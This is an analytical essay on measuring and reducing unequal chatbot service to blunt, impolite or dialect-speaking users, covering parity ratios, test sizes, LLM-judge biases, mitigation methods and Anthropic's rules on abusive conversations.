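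Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had language models reword test questions in the styles of 1,200 imaginary people. Because rewording can itself lower accuracy, they had a model check that each new version still contained the information needed for the answer. They also had the questions reworded in standard American English. If accuracy falls after that plain rewrite, only a further fall in an imaginary person's version counts as an effect of style. Most of the styles lowered accuracy compared with standard prompts.

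The study is good evidence that models are sensitive to style, but weaker evidence about how they treat any particular group, because no members of those groups wrote the prompts. Harvey and colleagues advise against using language models to imitate dialects, since the models tend to exaggerate them. Their own rule-based program left many questions unchanged when converting to Chicano English, and altered some Appalachian questions so heavily that they had to generate new ones. They consider text from actual speakers the best material, though it costs more.

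Blunt users often give fewer details as well as fewer courtesies, so even a perfect rewrite that changes only a request's tone misses part of what happens to them. Researchers can measure both effects with three versions of a request: a courteous one, a blunt one with the same details, and the words a blunt user actually typed. Suppose these get useful answers 90, 88 and 80 per cent of the time. Wording then accounts for two percentage points of the loss and missing details for eight. Researchers who compared only the first two versions would find hardly any problem, while those who compared only the first and third would wrongly attribute the whole loss to blunt wording.

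### A ratio for equal treatment

Elsweiler and colleagues suggested that future researchers develop a measure called Style-Response Parity, but did not define it. The simplest definition is a ratio:

R = average score of answers to style A ÷ average score of answers to style B

A ratio of 1 means equal scores. The next table gives the ratio for their simulated cooks, with hyper-efficient cooks as style A and engagement-seeking cooks as style B.

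| Assistant | Nuggets per step | Nuggets per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.59 ÷ 2.16 = 0.74 | 1.93 ÷ 1.61 = 1.20 |
| Llama | 1.87 ÷ 2.26 = 0.83 | 2.51 ÷ 1.91 = 1.31 |
| Qwen | 1.46 ÷ 2.02 = 0.72 | 2.45 ÷ 2.03 = 1.21 |

Brief cooks get 17 to 28 per cent fewer facts from every assistant, so they are worse off by the first measure. They are better off by the second because they get 20 to 31 per cent more facts for the same amount of reading. They also get more nuggets per watt-hour, with ratios from 1.12 to 1.30, but that measures the assistant's energy efficiency rather than the service they receive.

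More data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the study was so large that chance could move DeepSeek's 0.74 only to about 0.72 or 0.75. These ratios reflect both how many questions each cook asked and how fully the assistant answered.

A ratio of success rates can hide a serious gap when nearly all the answers are good. If a chatbot gives the right dose of a medicine to 99 per cent of polite users and 98 per cent of blunt ones, blunt users get the wrong dose twice as often, yet the ratio of right answers is 0.99, which is close to parity. Where mistakes are dangerous, researchers should also report the ratio of error rates and the difference between the two groups' rates in percentage points.

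### Which differences are unfair?

Choosing between facts per step and facts per word is partly a judgement about fairness, because it depends on what users are entitled to expect. The right measure also depends on the chatbot's purpose. Harvey and colleagues point out that declining to answer a direct question is usually poor service from a shop's chatbot, but can be good service from a tutor meant to help pupils work out the answer.

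An automatic check of whether a task succeeded can give different results from the judgements of the people it is meant to represent. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the people who played customers also rated the conversations. They rated 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check compared the final state of a database with the expected one, so it could mark a conversation as a failure even when the chatbot had rightly refused a request that broke the airline's rules.

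One workable approach is to list in advance the facts that anyone doing the task would need, with help from people who have done it, and score answers on those facts separately from everything else. For cooking questions, the list would include a warning not to cut into the duck's meat but not the history of béchamel sauce. If users who write brief messages got every necessary fact but fewer of the others, they would have little to complain about, as long as they could get the rest by asking. If they weren't given the warning, the difference would be unfair, especially to beginners, even though they hadn't asked for more.

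The score should also include effort, such as how many messages a user had to send and how much they had to read, because final success alone doesn't reflect it.

### From a style effect to a gap between groups

A parity ratio compares styles rather than groups of users, and each group may use both styles. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group's requests are brief and 40 per cent of another's, that the rest are engaged, and that DeepSeek's figures from the cooking study apply. The first group would get 0.6 × 1.59 + 0.4 × 2.16 = 1.82 nuggets per step, and the second would get 1.93. The groups' shares of brief requests differ by 0.2, and a brief request gets 0.57 fewer nuggets per step than an engaged one, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.11 nuggets per step, or about 6 per cent. Over a ten-step recipe, that is roughly one fact.

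Even when the average gap between groups is small, the gap between some individuals can be large. Someone who is always brief would get nearly six fewer facts over the same recipe than someone who is always engaged. Researchers should therefore report both gaps.

A chatbot may also treat members of two groups differently when they write in exactly the same way, for instance because it knows their names. This direct effect of identity needs a term of its own:

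gap = (difference in how often the groups use the style × effect of the style) + direct effect of identity

If the first group got 0.05 fewer nuggets than the second for identical requests, the total gap would be 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16. The direct effect may also depend on style. In the medical study, for example, slang changed the advice given to women more often than the advice given to men. Suppose the first group got 0.10 fewer nuggets than the second for identical brief requests, but the same number for identical engaged ones. Since 60 per cent of the first group's requests are brief, the direct effect would average 0.06, and the total gap would be 0.11 + 0.06 = 0.17.

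To estimate the two terms separately, researchers have to vary identity and style independently by pairing each wording with each name. When Van Koevering and Field did this with names and gendered wording, the second term was close to zero.

Researchers can also measure the whole gap directly by having members of both groups do the same tasks. Seshadri and colleagues had real people ask a shop's chatbot, built on GPT-4o, to make changes such as returning an order. The chatbot completed 50.6 per cent of the tasks for white Americans who said they spoke standard English, and 39.4 per cent for Black Americans who said they spoke African American English. The gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, it was nearly 19 percentage points, though only 22 speakers of African American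 English were in that age group. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller, and none was statistically significant.

This is some of the best evidence of unequal service, because real people wrote the messages and the outcome was a completed task. But it doesn't show how much of the gap came from dialect, how much from other features of style, and how much from differences in how people understood their instructions. Rewriting the participants' opening messages in standard English and sending them again would help separate these causes. This would be harder with whole conversations, because a different first reply can change what the user writes next.

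### How many questions does a test need?

Small differences take surprisingly large tests to detect. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time with one style and 82 per cent with another. If researchers ask different questions in each style, the number they need per style is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of right answers. The 7.85 comes from two customary choices: an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For 0.80 and 0.82, the formula gives about 6,000 questions in each style. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number.

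With 50 questions in each style, two scores around 80 per cent would have to differ by about 15 points before researchers could reasonably rule out chance. With 570 questions in each style, the difference would have to be between four and five points. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that a two-point gap could often be due to chance even on a test with a few thousand questions.

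Asking the same questions in both styles makes a test much more sensitive, because hard questions then lower both scores equally. The comparison then depends on how often the chatbot answers correctly in one style but not the other. If it answers 5 per cent of questions correctly only in the second style and 3 per cent only in the first, about 1,600 questions are enough to detect the two-point difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models.

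In Dobariya and Kumar's tone experiments, insults lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 3.9 points. The insulting and neutral prompts contained the same questions. If the questions had differed, a drop would have had to reach about 5.4 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the 3.9-point drop could easily have been luck.

Ten paraphrases of one question provide less evidence than ten different questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and measuring how much the result varies. The paper also cites an analysis in which Messing found that typical tests of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. A standard error measures how much a score would vary by chance. If it is 50 per cent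 too small, a test with a true margin of error of four points would report a margin of two.

Measuring how much groups differ in style, and separately how much style affects the answers, often takes fewer answers than measuring the gap between the groups directly. In the earlier example, polite requests got useful answers ten points more often than blunt ones, and the two groups got useful answers 84 and 86 per cent of the time. Detecting that two-point gap takes about 5,000 independent requests from each group. Detecting the ten-point effect of style takes about 200 requests in each style, and detecting that one group is blunt 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 takes about 100 people from each group, with one request apiece. Researchers could then multiply the two results to estimate the gap, but the estimate would miss any direct effect of identity and would carry the uncertainty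 of both measurements.

Researchers may find no significant difference even when service is unequal, since a small test will miss most small differences. To support a claim of equal service, they have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. If they would accept two points and the plausible range runs from a loss of three points to a gain of one, they have shown neither equality nor inequality. The tolerance is again a judgement, because two wrong answers in a hundred may matter far more in an app that gives drug doses than in a cooking app.

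### Logs and simulated users

Records of real conversations avoid the problem of artificial requests, but they make it hard to separate the effect of style from other factors. In the Searchable logs, for example, the effect of swearing is hard to separate from that of the problem's difficulty. Logs can also hide unfairness. If blunt users learn to write longer requests after several poor answers, their later conversations will look successful, and users who give up will be missing from the later logs. Following the same users from their first conversation would reveal some of this.

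Simulated users are cheaper and easier to control, but they often lack the styles that researchers want to test. In the customer service tests by Zhou and colleagues, 29.0 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o's default style would have almost no blunt users to study.

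Simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at the start and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. The chatbot completed 63.6 per cent of tasks for people and up to 77.8 per cent for simulated customers. Simulations are therefore likely to overstate a chatbot's success with real people, and the error may not be the same for everyone. When Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated and real success rates at six levels of difficulty, the rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English. A test that used only simulated customers would have been least reliable for the group that got the worst service.

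The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2 per cent of the failures with real people mainly to the user, compared with 40.0 per cent of those with simulated users. The chatbot may still have contributed to failures attributed to the user, because people can misunderstand a badly worded reply. Simulated users rarely misunderstand in the same ways, so a simulation will miss many of these cases.

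Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it a realistic simulated user. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated users to be less polite brought the results closer to those of some groups of real users. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini more detailed instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the conclusions hold.

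### When a model marks the answers

Researchers who need to score thousands of answers often use a language model as the judge, which creates a particular problem for studies of style. If blunt requests get short replies and polite ones get long replies, a judge that gives longer text higher scores will rate the replies to polite users as better, whether or not the extra words help. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge that scores a long, vague guide to a network fault above the single command that would fix it.

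Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested LLM judges on summaries of 200 news articles. Four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, preferred the longer of two summaries in 74 per cent of the cases where they made a clear choice, although the preferred summary was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers required all the summaries of an article to be about the same length, the figure fell to 57 per cent. Some of the original preference may have been reasonable, because a longer summary can include more of the article, so a judge's choice between summaries of unequal length is hard to interpret.

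Newer language-model judges can be biased against padded answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven models as judges, five of them released in 2026. They used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and added padding to one answer in each pair. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, rewarded the padding. All five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised it, and sometimes rejected the better answer because of it.

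If blunt users got short, correct answers and polite users got the same facts with padding, scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo might suggest that the chatbot treated blunt users unfairly, while scores from a 2026 judge model might suggest that it treated polite users unfairly. Researchers should use more than one judge model and report answer length alongside the scores.

Tone is a problem for both old and new judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight programs that choose between answers without writing any text. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical program's share of correct verdicts fell from 99 to 42 per cent. The 2026 language models were also biased in this test. Some of the rewrites may have made the answers less clear, in which case a lower score would be partly deserved. But a chatbot that copies its users' emotions could easily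 produce answers that differ in tone, and a judge might then wrongly rate some of them as less helpful.

Judges may also favour one answer because of where it appears. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and found that, when they had to choose, the judges picked the same position both times in 24 to 53 per cent of cases. Lukassen and colleagues found that this bias had almost disappeared from the 2026 judges. The two results don't conflict, because Zarei and colleagues used older judges and very similar summaries. Their remedy, which is to let the judge declare a tie and have it assess each criterion before choosing, is still sensible when answers are close. Together these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent, though a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

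Formatting can matter even more than order. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that the largest bias in five judges was about style, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose. If engaged requests got answers with more headings and bullet points than blunt requests did, a judge with this bias would overstate how much better those answers were. Removing the formatting before scoring would prevent this, but it would also hide a real advantage if the layout helps people follow the instructions.

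Researchers can test a judge with the same method they use on a chatbot. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes such a test for a model that scores call-centre staff. The researchers alter how often an employee says "please", or make a formal apology casual, and check whether the score changes. For a study of chatbots, they could write a curt and a warm version of the same answer, with identical facts, and reject any judge that consistently scored the two differently on usefulness. They should also show the judge a neutral version of the user's question, so that the user's manners can't influence the score.

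Human raters can be biased too. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, they favoured longer responses by 12.9 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the model judges. Specific questions should reduce the influence of length on both. Raters asked whether an answer gives the depth of the cut and warns against reaching the meat have much less room to favour long or friendly text than raters asked which answer is better.

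## What could make service more even, and at what cost?

Blunt users can get worse answers because a model handles their wording badly, because they leave out details it needs, or because they never ask for facts they would have wanted. These problems need different remedies. In the earlier example of one request in three versions, missing details caused most of the gap in answer quality, so a developer who corrected only for wording would leave most of that gap.

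### Rewriting requests before answering them

A developer can have one model rewrite each request in standard, courteous language before another model answers it. Zhang and Yu (2025) tried this at Amazon in *Mind the Gap*. They trained a small model on 13,000 opening messages sent to human agents to recognise what customers wanted, then tested it on 1,357 messages sent to chatbots. They give "paris next month. flights hotels?" as an example of the curt style people often use with chatbots.

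When another model rewrote the curt messages to resemble those sent to people, accuracy fell by 1.9 per cent. Zhang and Yu publish only relative changes, but on a test of that size the fall can't amount to more than about 26 extra mistakes, so it may be due to chance. They suspect that rewriting obscured small clues to what the customer wanted. Rewriting also can't supply missing details, so a courteous version of the Paris message would still lack a departure city unless the model made one up.

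Rewriting looks more promising for dialect. Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, gave a model two roles. As translator, it used a short description of a dialect to translate the user's question into standard American English. In the second role, it answered the question from an app's privacy policy. The translator then reread the original question and could send the answer back for revision up to twice. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for choosing the sentences that answer a question.

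| Model | Standard American English | Weakest dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.394 | 0.301 | 0.093 |
| GPT-4o mini with translation and review | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 with translation and review | 0.549 | 0.520 | 0.029 |

The gaps shrank by about three-quarters or more. But GPT-4o mini's score also rose by half for questions in standard English, which needed no translation, so much of the benefit must come from the new instructions and the review of each answer. Another test supports this. Removing the description of the dialect lowered the average score before the review from 0.577 to 0.521, but the score after the review was 0.589, almost as high as the 0.597 with the description.

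The review also introduced some errors. It changed the answer to 23 per cent of the questions. Of those changes, 63 per cent corrected a mistake and 24 per cent introduced one. The method didn't always narrow the gap either. When the prompts included worked examples, a small DeepSeek model's gap grew slightly, from 0.064 to 0.073.

The test was probably easier than real use. Klisura and colleagues produced the dialect questions by applying grammatical rules to standard English, so the translator mostly had to undo those rules. Real speakers also differ in vocabulary and in what they leave unsaid. A chatbot would have to identify the user's dialect before translating, and a wrong guess could be insulting as well as unhelpful.

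Each extra step takes time and computing power. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a paper on training models to cope with reworded prompts, makes this objection to rewriting prompts and adds that it leaves the answering model as inconsistent as before. Klisura and colleagues themselves warn that translation into standard English may reinforce the dominant way of speaking. A chatbot could reduce both risks by showing users its interpretation when it is unsure, but users would then have to check it.

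### Training a model to look past the wording

Zhang and Yu had more success when they changed the training. They had a model rewrite the 13,000 messages twice, once in a curt, ungrammatical style and once in an elaborate one. Training on the originals and both rewrites raised accuracy by 2.9 per cent. Training on the elaborate versions alone lowered it by 1.8 per cent, and training on the curt ones alone lowered it by 2.6 per cent, even though real messages to chatbots are curt.

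They conclude that models need to learn from a variety of styles. That is plausible, but the mixed collection was also three times as large as the others, and more examples often help by themselves. They could have ruled out the effect of size by comparing the mixed collection with an equally large one in a single style.

A more direct method is to reward a model for giving the same information however a question is worded. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, did this with a very small Llama model. They grouped prompts that should get the same answer, such as two requests for advice on where to do a master's in AI, one ending "I am a boy" and the other "I am a girl". They then rewarded the model for giving informative answers and for keeping the amount of information similar within each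 group. After training, its answers about jobs and investments varied less.

The weakness is that they measured information using entropy, a statistic that reflects how varied and unpredictable a text is, not which facts it contains. A model could recommend engineering to the boy and teaching to the girl in equally varied language and still get a perfect consistency score. Service could also be equal but poor, for example if a developer cut everyone's cooking instructions to "Score the skin". A better reward would count the necessary facts in each answer and penalise the model whenever any style got fewer of them.

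Training of this kind also needs believable examples of each style, because a model trained on inaccurate ones would learn to respond to speech that nobody uses. *DialectLLM* (2026), which describes a system for generating conversations in different dialects, reports that many native-speaker linguists found the grammatical changes in early samples too extreme or wrongly applied. Some dialogues had "y'all" where speakers would say "youse", and for Australian English a model replaced "eggplant" with "aubergine", although Australians say "eggplant".

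A single fix may not be enough. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the test of reasoning problems in African American English on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and every model family still did worse than in standard English. To test whether the cause was how models split unfamiliar spellings into tokens, Yang made nine smaller models read the problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. Yang argues that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of a model's development, so a fix at one stage can improve one measurement and leave users no better off.

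### Changing what raters reward

Politeness ratings vary with the rater's background, so companies could recruit a wider range of people for preference tuning. This helps only if the new raters can affect the result. Suppose that when a request is blunt, 40 per cent of a company's existing raters prefer a full answer and the rest prefer a short one. The company then adds raters from a community in which 70 per cent prefer the full answer. If the new raters make up a fifth of the panel, the overall share preferring the full answer rises to 46 per cent, and tuning will still favour the short one.

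A company could give the newcomers' judgements more weight, or train a reward model for each community and look for answers that do well with all of them. Either way, it would have to decide which communities count and hold personal information about raters. An easier change is to ask raters whether an answer contains the necessary facts, instead of which answer they prefer.

Developers could also correct the reward model. If it scores long answers higher because of their length, they can estimate how much each extra word adds to the score and subtract that amount, though this could penalise an answer that needs the extra words to give a warning. If it scores short answers higher when the user is blunt, they can train it on each comparison twice, once with the request worded politely and once bluntly, marking the same answer as better both times. But some raters may be right that a blunt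 request such as "Next step" calls for a shorter reply, and this correction would override their judgement.

Adding a flat bonus to the scores for requests in a disadvantaged style would be a poor correction. Yang had ten reward models score the same right answers to problems in standard English and in African American English. On average, they scored answers higher with the standard version for programming problems and with the dialect version for logic and planning, though the differences were small. A bonus for dialect would widen the differences in logic and planning. Preference tuning also compares several answers to one request, so if every answer to a dialect speaker loses the same number of points, their order doesn't change and there is nothing for a bonus to correct. Developers need to find out whether the user's style changes which answer scores highest.

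### Asking users what they want

With all these methods, the chatbot still has to guess from a message how much the user wants to know. A cooking app could instead ask once whether the user wants brief or full instructions and whether they have cooked the dish before. The user's manners would then matter less, because the app would no longer need them as a clue. Kumar, one of the researchers behind the tone experiments, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that conversational interfaces have drawbacks and that structured ones, where software sends requests in a fixed form, have some value.

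Many people never change their settings, so most users would get the default. A beginner might choose brief instructions without knowing what they leave out, so safety warnings should appear at every setting. In most chatbots, a setting is also just another line of text in the model's input, so the model might still give polite users more information. Researchers could test this by sending versions of the same request that differ only in politeness at each setting.

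A chatbot can give a short answer and offer more detail without requiring users to change any settings. The cook who types "Next step" would read "Score the fat without cutting into the meat, then season it. Do you want to know how deep to cut?" This remedy has better evidence than most. In an experiment by Frummet and colleagues, an assistant's hints led people to ask more questions, although humans wrote the assistant's replies.

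An offer requires one more message from the user, and an offer after every step of a long recipe would soon be annoying. It also works only if the first answer already contains what everyone needs, because a person in a hurry will ignore the offer and should still be able to cook the dish.

### Who should do the adapting?

Some designers would object to making answers alike, because matching a user's style can be good service. Someone who writes a very short message, for example, may well want a short answer. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research by Thomas and colleagues on spoken searches for information, in which conversations went more smoothly and the assistant's errors did less harm when it matched the user's style.

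However, chatbots don't match everyone equally. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far replies take on features of the user's English, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. Five chatbots in public use scored between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling but no more than 0.01 for African American English. A Londoner who writes "colour" will sometimes get "colour" back, while a speaker of African American English nearly always gets standard English. This doesn't prove that the chatbots favour prestigious varieties, because spelling is easier to copy than grammar.

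Kou and colleagues then used pairs of replies to train a small model to match how much dialect its users wrote. For dialect speakers, they rewarded a reply with about as much dialect as the request over both a standard English reply and a caricature with dialect in every sentence. For speakers of standard English, they rewarded a standard reply over the caricature. The model's score rose from almost 0 to 0.18, and it used no noticeable dialect with speakers of standard English. Another copy of the model, given similar training without the pairs that penalised caricature or unwanted dialect, answered Singaporean English with more than twice as much dialect as the user had written.

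The better method still failed three of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues set in advance. It didn't match how much dialect each person used, and it sometimes answered in dialect after a user had asked for standard English. On a larger model it had hardly any effect. Kou and colleagues didn't test whether anyone found the replies more useful, and they conclude that speakers should decide whether a chatbot answers in their dialect. Some may well prefer that it doesn't, since GPT models that imitated users in Fleisig and colleagues' study produced stereotypes.

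A second objection is that people can learn to prompt, as they learned new habits for search engines and text messages. The most useful lesson, to say what you need to know, is simple and works in any tone. Courtesy makes so little difference to most answers that hardly anyone would have to practise it.

But advice about manner goes out of date quickly. In *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*, Ross (2026) describes recommending polite prompts in early AI workshops for teachers, and later giving up politeness in private use to save time and electricity. Mehta and colleagues found no manner that worked best across all their languages and models, so a user who learned what suited one chatbot might have to start again with the next. Elsweiler and colleagues argue that reducing conversation to whatever suits a machine puts technical limits ahead of people's needs, and may disadvantage groups whose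 styles are rare in the training data.

The effort of learning also falls unevenly. Someone who spends ten seconds rewording each of 20 messages a week loses about three hours a year, while a person whose ordinary English already suits the model loses no time. The voice technology user quoted earlier was making this extra effort.

The two sides disagree less if they separate how a chatbot answers from what it tells people. Prabhune and colleagues give the example of a product warranty, where a chatbot may adapt its tone to the customer but should describe the same cover to everyone. They accept that a tutor or a health adviser should also vary the content, for reasons such as a pupil's progress or a patient's pregnancy. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, similarly accepts that much of models' usefulness comes from inferring things about their users, but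 holds that the answer to some prompts shouldn't depend on who is asking. It is reasonable to change what users are told because of needs they state, but not because they left out "please". Teaching people to include the relevant details makes sense, since no system can answer without them, but developers are better placed than users to remove a penalty for grammar or directness.

### Blunt is not abusive

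A company can help users equally well whatever their everyday manners and still refuse to tolerate abuse. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution in case the models have some form of welfare, about which the company is highly uncertain. Claude may end a conversation only if several attempts to redirect it have failed or the user asks, and must not do so when someone may be in immediate danger of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat at once or edit an earlier message to continue the old one.

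A mistake under that rule does little more than annoy an innocent user. A newer rule in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, carries heavier penalties. It bars "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company may warn users it suspects of breaking the policy, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts.

Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, quotes Anthropic's announcement, which says that the ban is for extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose" and that ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research fall outside it. These exemptions matter a great deal to people who swear, but the relevant part of the policy doesn't repeat them, although the parts on hacking and surveillance do list what they allow.

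Someone has to decide what counts as sustained, needless abuse. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, Claude can also end extreme conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A programmer may swear 30 times in an afternoon at a tool that keeps breaking their software. A system that counted insults might flag this as sustained abuse, even though it comes from frustration, which Anthropic says it exempts. About half of the hostile messages in the Searchable logs came after something had gone wrong. If a chatbot served one group worse, people in that group would therefore have more cause to swear and could end up breaking the rule more often.

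Another risk is mistaking coarse but friendly speech for abuse, since older toxicity filters flagged African American English as offensive more often than other English. If real cruelty is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is cruel, and a detector catches all of these but also flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 cruel ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Claude's repeated attempts to redirect a conversation should make such mistakes rarer, because they give a friendly user several chances to show they mean no harm.

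Consistency training may help here too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, to give the same label when a text's style changes but its meaning doesn't. After training, the models changed their labels less often, even for styles they hadn't trained on, such as legal language and pirate talk. But the researchers restyled chatbots' replies, not users' messages, and pirate talk isn't the speech of a group that companies are likely to treat unfairly. Abuse is also harder to separate from style than dangerous instructions are, because an insult reworded politely may no longer be an insult. An abuse detector has to allow coarse words between friends but still flag the same words in an attack.

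Outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic draws this line. Goa reported in October 2026 that the company had published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, and without those figures outsiders can't work out error rates for speakers of different dialects or languages. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers violations of all its policies and predates the rule on cruelty. A useful audit would collect conversations full of swearing from several communities, have members of each community confirm that the conversations are harmless, and publish how often the system ended or flagged them.
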